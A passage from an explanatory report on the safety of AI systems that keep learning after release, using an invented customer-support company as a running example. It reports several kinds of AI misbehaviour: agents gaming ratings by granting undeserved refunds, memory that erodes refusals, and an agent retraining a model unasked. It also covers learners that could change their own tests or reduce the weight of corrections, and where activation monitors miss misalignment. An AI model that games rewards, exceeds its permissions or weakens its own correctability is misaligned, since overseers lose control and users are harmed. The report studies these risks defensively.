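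The A/B test was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A model that learns to win ratings will do well on a test that counts them. The support company also trains on ratings, so during the staged release it tracks things the training doesn't reward, such as requests for a human, promised refunds, and customers who come back within a week with the same problem.

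The case also shows why the company should test the exact combination of model and prompt that will go live. If it changes the assistant's prompt on the same day as the model, it has to test the new model with the new prompt. Otherwise, customers may be the first to encounter problems caused by the two changes interacting.

### How many updates people can check

Expert testers gave OpenAI its only warning before the release, but people can read only so many conversations. The number of updates they can check is:

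updates per week = reviewers × reading hours per week / reading hours per update

If a conversation takes two minutes to read and a reviewer reads 300 for each update, each update takes ten hours to check. A full-time reviewer who can read for 30 hours a week can check three updates in that time. Checking every nightly update would take 70 hours a week, which would require three reviewers.

At Cursor's fastest pace, a company would release about 34 updates a week and need 12 reviewers to read 300 conversations per update. A bad habit that appears in 1% of conversations would have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample that size. A single reviewer could read only about 27 conversations per update, which would reduce the chance to 24%.

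Under the support company's change plan, one reviewer spends ten hours a week reading a single sample. The company can staff this, but a habit that appears in 1% of conversations could affect 1,400 conversations between readings. If the company could correct no more than 400, it would need a reading every two days, which would take 35 hours a week and a second reviewer. A company that wants a person to check every update but has only ten hours a week for checking should release updates once a week.

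### Monitors that read activations

Since people can't check everything, an automatic monitor could pick out the checkpoints that need attention. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads a model's activations to track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

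1. Before fine-tuning, find a direction d of length 1 for each trait, in much the same way as for preventive steering.
2. At each checkpoint, give the model 115 neutral prompts and average its activations at one layer.
3. For each trait, calculate (new average − original average) · d, which measures how far the model has moved in that direction.
4. Feed the seven results into a statistical model that predicts how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. Flag it if the prediction is above 6%.

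The team fitted the statistical model to fine-tuning runs on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time. The team also tried simpler measures on the same checkpoints.

| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
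| One direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the LoRA update | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The last row supports the case against relying on distance alone, since the size of the update missed half of the dangerous checkpoints.

The monitor seldom gave early warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the behaviour crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It is therefore mainly a quick way to decide when to run longer tests.

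Nearly half of the checkpoints in this experiment were dangerous, and the proportion should be far lower in a nightly service. If one update in 100 were dangerous, the monitor would probably catch all ten dangerous updates in 1,000. But with a 2% false-alarm rate, it would also flag about 20 of the 990 safe updates, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The real proportion of false alarms may be lower, because all five in the experiment came from runs that later became dangerous, and the 12 runs that stayed safe produced none.

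A bigger difficulty for a system that learns every night is that the monitor's accuracy depends on the conditions under which engineers calibrated it. When the team trained all the parameters instead of a LoRA adapter, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model that was not used to calibrate it, it missed all of them, and it still missed 16.4% after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make detection reliable again. The support company would have to calibrate the monitor on version 1 and measure every later version against version 1. If it reset the baseline each night, the new baseline could include a fault that the monitor had missed.

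### Measuring behaviour as well

Kaplan compared Nghiem and colleagues' readings with a test of behaviour. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 examples of medical advice, and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then asked the model 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would decline resources or influence that its task didn't require. Another language model classified the answers.

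To measure how much the results vary by chance, he asked every version all of the questions twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rounds excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, which is the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so more questions would improve the test more than a better classifier would.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers, relative to a copy trained only on correct advice. The last column shows how far the internal reading for power-seeking moved, as a fraction of how far it moved in the copy trained only on harmful advice.

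| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

A model trained on 75% harmful advice looked unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but the same model gave far fewer acceptable answers with reasoning turned off. About 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change in this model. It did not seem to be concealing bad intentions, because less than 2% of its replies combined misaligned reasoning with an acceptable answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning first.

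An operator who tests with reasoning on and later shortens the reasoning to save money may release a fault that didn't appear in testing. If the support assistant reasons, the company should run the disclosure test with both full and shortened reasoning.

A large movement in the internal readings shows that training has changed the model, but not that the change is harmful. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards did, but the model behaved no worse on these questions. Kaplan recommends comparing the model with a matched copy trained without the suspect data. The evidence comes from two small models, with only one training run for most of the mixtures, so the point at which reasoning stops hiding the change may differ elsewhere.

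Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can also hide drift. In Kaplan's preliminary experiment, the average over seven kinds hardly moved, while acceptable answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeTune, a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models. SafeTune measures drift as the fall in a model's average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. If refusals on one set fell from 95% to 60% and the others stayed the same, the average would fall by only five points. The library reports wrongful refusals separately, so a model that refuses everything can't offset them with its high refusal rate on harmful requests.

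### What reversal does not undo

Before the support company can reverse a fault, it has to find out when the fault began. Suppose a reviewer notices on night 40 that the assistant promises refunds too freely. The company can test the checkpoint from night 20. If the fault is already present, the company tests night 10 next, and if not, night 30. Halving the range each time finds the night it began in at most six tests, provided that the fault persisted once it appeared and that each test is large enough to detect it.

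Restoring the earlier checkpoint also discards everything useful that the assistant has learned since. Seth and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to repair the faulty model. One method, like Safe LoRA, starts from the change that safety training made to the weights. It then adds a multiple of that change to the faulty model. This takes seconds, but researchers disagree about whether safety can be separated from other abilities in this way. The company should restore a good version first, then put any repaired version through the full procedure, like any other update.

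Reversal also leaves behind the data that the faulty version produced. Suppose a faulty update goes live on Monday morning and the company reverses it on Friday morning. Because conversations wait two days before training, the assistant trained on Monday's in Wednesday night's update and on Tuesday's in Thursday night's. The reversal removes those updates, but the conversations from Wednesday and Thursday are still in the queue. If the company trains on them, the restored assistant may learn the same habit again.

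The company records which version replied in each conversation, so it can remove all of those replies. The customers' questions are still useful, and version 1 can write new answers to them. The ratings are harder to correct. Customers who received easy refunds all week may rate the restored assistant lower for refusing them, and those ratings would push the next updates back towards the fault. The company should therefore leave ratings of refund conversations out of training for a few weeks.

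Reversing an update also cannot undo what users have already read or done. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received lines celebrating hunger from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. That user was only testing the model, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and others may have followed similar advice before the earlier version was restored.

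The support assistant handles 80,000 conversations in the four days from Monday to Friday. If it promised an undeserved refund in 1% of them, 800 customers now expect money. The company has to search its logs for those customers and decide whether to honour the promises. If the assistant instead disclosed account data, the company has to warn the people affected.

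## Learning that happens outside the weights

The support company can restore version 1 in minutes, but this won't remove a fault that was never in the weights. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on what has worked and reads them at the start of each conversation. It writes that offering a refund early leads to good ratings. Restoring version 1's parameters doesn't delete that note, so version 1 will read it too.

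A model's reply depends on its parameters and on the text it receives. Adding a stored number, m, to the one-parameter model shows how little the parameters may matter:

output = w × input + m

With w = 1, m = 0 and an input of 2, the output is 2. Training can raise the output to 6 by changing w to 3, but the company's caps would slow that change. Storing m = 4 also raises the output to 6, in a single write and without changing w. Documents the assistant looks up and small programs it saves for reuse work the same way as m.

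### Experiments with stored experience

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how stored text changes an agent's behaviour when its weights stay fixed. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems three times and summarise the strategies that helped. They then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its input. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the strategies to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor fully complied. Because the comparison used no stored text, some of the drop in refusals may come from the longer input rather than the strategies' content.

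A second experiment is closer to the support assistant. The team wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro repeated actions that had scored well, even though doing so went against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical assistant told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the models acted against those interests in any case. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the experiment shows how easily memory can mislead a model, but not how often it would in real use.

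They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behavior was steady until round 60, then got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had shortly before granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The exact timing is uncertain because the test had only ten questions, but this single entry seems to have been enough to cause the decline. A company that watches only for gradual drift could miss such a sudden change.

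Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

A program saved from a harmless task can be dangerous when reused in another. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on pairs of tasks that posed this risk, and on average the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Some failures came from faulty programs, and others from using sound programs without the necessary checks.

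### Limits on stored memory

Each limit on training has a matching limit on memory. The rules here are for the invented support company, and the numbers are illustrative. "Shared notes" are notes the assistant may read in any conversation.

| Limit | Rule for memory | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At most 200 shared notes of up to 50 words | Distance from version 1 |
| Source records | Every note lists the conversations, accounts and earlier notes behind it | Log of training conversations |
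| Expiry | Shared notes lapse after 90 days | New approval after 90 days |
| Review | A member of staff approves each shared note, and the nightly tests run with all notes loaded | Tests before release |
| Separation | The assistant reads a customer's own notes only after that customer passes verification | Cap on conversations per account |

The size limit keeps the notes short enough to read. Two hundred notes of 50 words each take about 50 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. If 1% of the 20,000 daily conversations produced a note and nobody deleted any, the company would have 73,000 notes after a year, which would take about 300 hours to read.

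Source records have to include earlier notes because a summary can remain after its sources are deleted. If the assistant condenses ten notes into one and the company later deletes a false note, the false claim may remain in the summary.

Expiry also limits how many notes are in force. The number settles at about the notes added per day times their lifetime in days, so adding two a day that each last 90 days gives about 180. Staff may renew a note after checking that it is still true. Frequent use must not renew a note automatically, because a note that encourages refunds will be popular with customers and could stay in force even if it is false.

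Reviewing notes one at a time can miss notes that are unsafe only in combination. The assistant might have one note that callers who passed verification earlier the same day needn't repeat it, and another that it should continue from an earlier conversation when a caller mentions one. Together, these notes might let a stranger skip verification by claiming to be calling back. The disclosure test therefore has to run on the complete set of notes. The approved version also has to include that set as well as the parameters, so that a rollback restores both.

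Staff can't read the private notes of every customer, so the company restricts the notes to a few fixed fields, such as the product version, the preferred language and any open problem. The database enforces the separation between customers because the assistant might ignore an instruction to keep them separate. Without separation, a note could reveal one customer's account data to another caller, even though the assistant never opened the account record. An attacker could also plant a note that changes how the assistant treats everyone.

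### Text or weights

The best argument for having a system store what it learns as text is that people can read and delete it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on agents that learn after release, adds that a filter can then check what an agent retained as well as what it was shown. Its authors generally favour text, and they hope companies will not release agents whose updates are both unlimited and unreadable.

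They also say that storing what an agent learns as text is in one way more dangerous than storing it in weights. If everything an agent has learned is in files, it can copy itself by copying the files, without stealing any weights. Shared files can also spread one instance's goals to others. Programming tools already have an early form of this sharing, in which several agents work from the same instruction file. Long memories are also hard to test before release, because a tester can't easily recreate months of connected experience.

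A reviewer can't tell what a note will do just by reading it. The strategies that halved the coding agent's refusals came from ordinary software repairs, so a reviewer looking for harmful advice would probably have approved most of them. A note is easier to remove than a change in the weights, but its effects still need testing.

Text may also teach less effectively than weight updates. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, compared several ways of answering questions about long documents. On documents of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, a model with the full text in its input answered 38.0% correctly, and one with a summary answered 39.3%. Their method, SCoL, which writes the text into selected layers piece by piece, reached 42.3%. On documents twice as long, the figures were 35.5%, 36.0% and 37.0%, but that test had only 20 documents with one question each,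 so a one-point difference is a fifth of a question. Ordinary fine-tuning on one piece after another did much worse than using text. It scored 23.0% on the longer documents, below the 29.5% of a model that had not seen them.

The support company does not consider these gains large enough to give up the ability to delete a wrong fact. It keeps prices, policies and outages in text, and uses training for tone and the order of questions, which are hard to write down as facts.

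### Models that write their own training data

Some systems turn text into weight changes by writing their own training material. The best known is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop teaches a model one passage:

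1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", usually a list of statements that follow from it.
2. Software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the software runs the inner loop three times on each self-edit. For each passage, the software keeps the self-edit that led to the best answers, then fine-tunes the original model to write more like the ones it kept. One round takes 750 small training runs, which last about six hours in total on two Nvidia H100 chips. The team ran two rounds.

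They then tested Qwen2.5-7B on new passages, which it learned either individually or 200 at once. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

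In a second test, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. The self-edit specified how to vary the examples, the learning rate and the number of passes. The model solved none of the puzzles without training, 20% with self-edits it had not learned to write, and 72.5% after SEAL's outer loop. The test used only eight puzzles, which the team had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. The model solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

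SEAL's reward counts only correct answers about the current passage. When the team taught the model eight passages in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, which the reward didn't penalize. A change in how often the model refuses harmful requests wouldn't have affected the reward either. Shao and colleagues found such a change in another system, Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself programming tasks and learns by solving them. The model's safety scores fell steadily during training, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. In one model, a round of safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

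### Work since SEAL

*STABLE* (Hoy and Celik, 2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures how much the model has forgotten before merging an edit. If the loss exceeds a budget, the gate shrinks the edit until it fits, or rejects it. Over sequences of eight edits, limiting lost answers produced better results than limiting KL divergence or lost confidence, although the models drifted about as far in all three cases. This is modest support for limiting changes in behaviour instead of how far the model drifts, because the published comparison uses the better of two evaluations for each measure.

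Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, gave the model more freedom by letting it design its own instructions for writing self-edits and choose the main training settings. Its best result was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instructions, and its designs soon became very similar to one another. Showing it past successes and failures helped for a while but could make the designs converge faster.

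SCoL, the method from the long-document test, also addresses forgetting. The model chooses which layers to update, and its reward is:

reward = accuracy on the new passage − λ × average accuracy lost on earlier passages

Wang, Gupta and colleagues taught a model 100 passages in succession and re-ran SEAL for comparison.

| Method | Correct just after each passage | Correct on earlier passages at the end |
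|---|---|---|
| No learning | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| SCoL, no penalty for forgetting | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| SCoL | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always update the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

SCoL forgot far less than SEAL, but at the end it still answered fewer questions about the passages than a model that had never studied them. With a fixed choice of layers, the model retained almost as much, so letting it choose the layers mainly helped it learn new passages. These results would not justify letting the support assistant write its own lessons every night.

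### Keeping the controls out of the learner's reach

In SEAL's puzzle test, the model chose its learning rate, but the researchers wrote the reward, held the test answers and discarded any settings that needed more than 375 steps. If the model had been able to change those too, a high score would no longer have shown that it had learned anything.

In the support company's trial, the highest learning rate scored one percentage point higher on product questions than the rate the company chose, but it raised disclosures from 8 to 41. A learner that set its own rate based on its product-question score could easily pick the highest one. If it controlled the data filter, it could discard the conversations that count against it. If it controlled the tests, it could pass by raising the limit of ten disclosures. It wouldn't need to intend any harm, because it could use any setting it can change to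 raise its score.

An agent may also use such access without being told to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reports a 2026 experiment in which a coding agent retrained a model although nobody had asked it to.

The company therefore divides the permissions. The assistant can propose shared notes but can't save them. The training software can read the screened data and write a checkpoint to a holding area. Separate release software runs the tests and moves a checkpoint into service if it passes. Only staff can change the learning rate, the filter, the tests or the permissions, and each change takes two people. The assistant still has some influence over what it learns because its replies end up in its training data, so the company can't replace screening with access controls.

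### Systems that change how they learn

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a system able to alter its own learning process needs a different safety analysis. Tests show how the current version behaves, but a system that can rewrite its update rule might pass them all while becoming harder to correct. They want every change a system makes to itself to preserve "teachability", their term for the ability to keep learning from corrections.

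In the one-parameter model, suppose the learner multiplies every human correction by a number c that it can change itself:

new w = old w − learning rate × c × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.05, a starting w of 1 and a target of 3, a correction moves w to 1.8 if c is 1. If the learner has lowered c to 0.1, the same correction moves w only to 1.08. At c = 0, the training software still runs every night, but corrections don't change w.

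One reply is that online-learning theory can already describe such a system. The theory measures regret:

regret = learner's total error − total error of the best fixed parameter

For simple problems, suitable learning rules keep regret growing more slowly than the number of examples, even if an opponent chooses the examples. An analyst can treat c and w together as the learner's state, with one larger rule that describes how both change.

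Wang, Dorchen and Jin partly accept this objection. They agree that the theory can describe some changes a learner makes to itself, but point out that its guarantees assume a specified update rule and a specified set of possible models. In the example, if c stays at 0, w stays at 1 and the error is 16 on every example, while the best fixed parameter has no error. Regret after n examples is 16n, so the theory still describes the learner accurately, but its guarantee no longer holds. A guarantee is still possible if the learner can choose only among, say, three values of c above zero, using a rule it can't change. The disagreement is therefore more about whether some part of the learning process stays fixed than about theory.

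Their own experiment adds little evidence. They trained a small classifier past a set limit and then gave it a fixed set of corrections. The corrections raised its accuracy by 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for a classifier that had stopped at the limit, and the stated uncertainties were several times larger than the difference. The classifier also only trained for longer and never changed its own update rule.

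Their proposed test is useful even for a system with a fixed rule, like the support assistant. The company's 90-day approval already compares how quickly version 1 and the current version learn new material. The company can also train copies of both on the same 50 corrections, such as a change in the refund period from 30 days to 14. It then asks both copies 200 refund questions worded differently from the corrections. If the current version has learned the 50 examples but still gives the old answer to the other questions, it is storing corrections as exceptions. The company runs the test with and without the stored notes, because an old note about the 30-day period could also cause the old answers.
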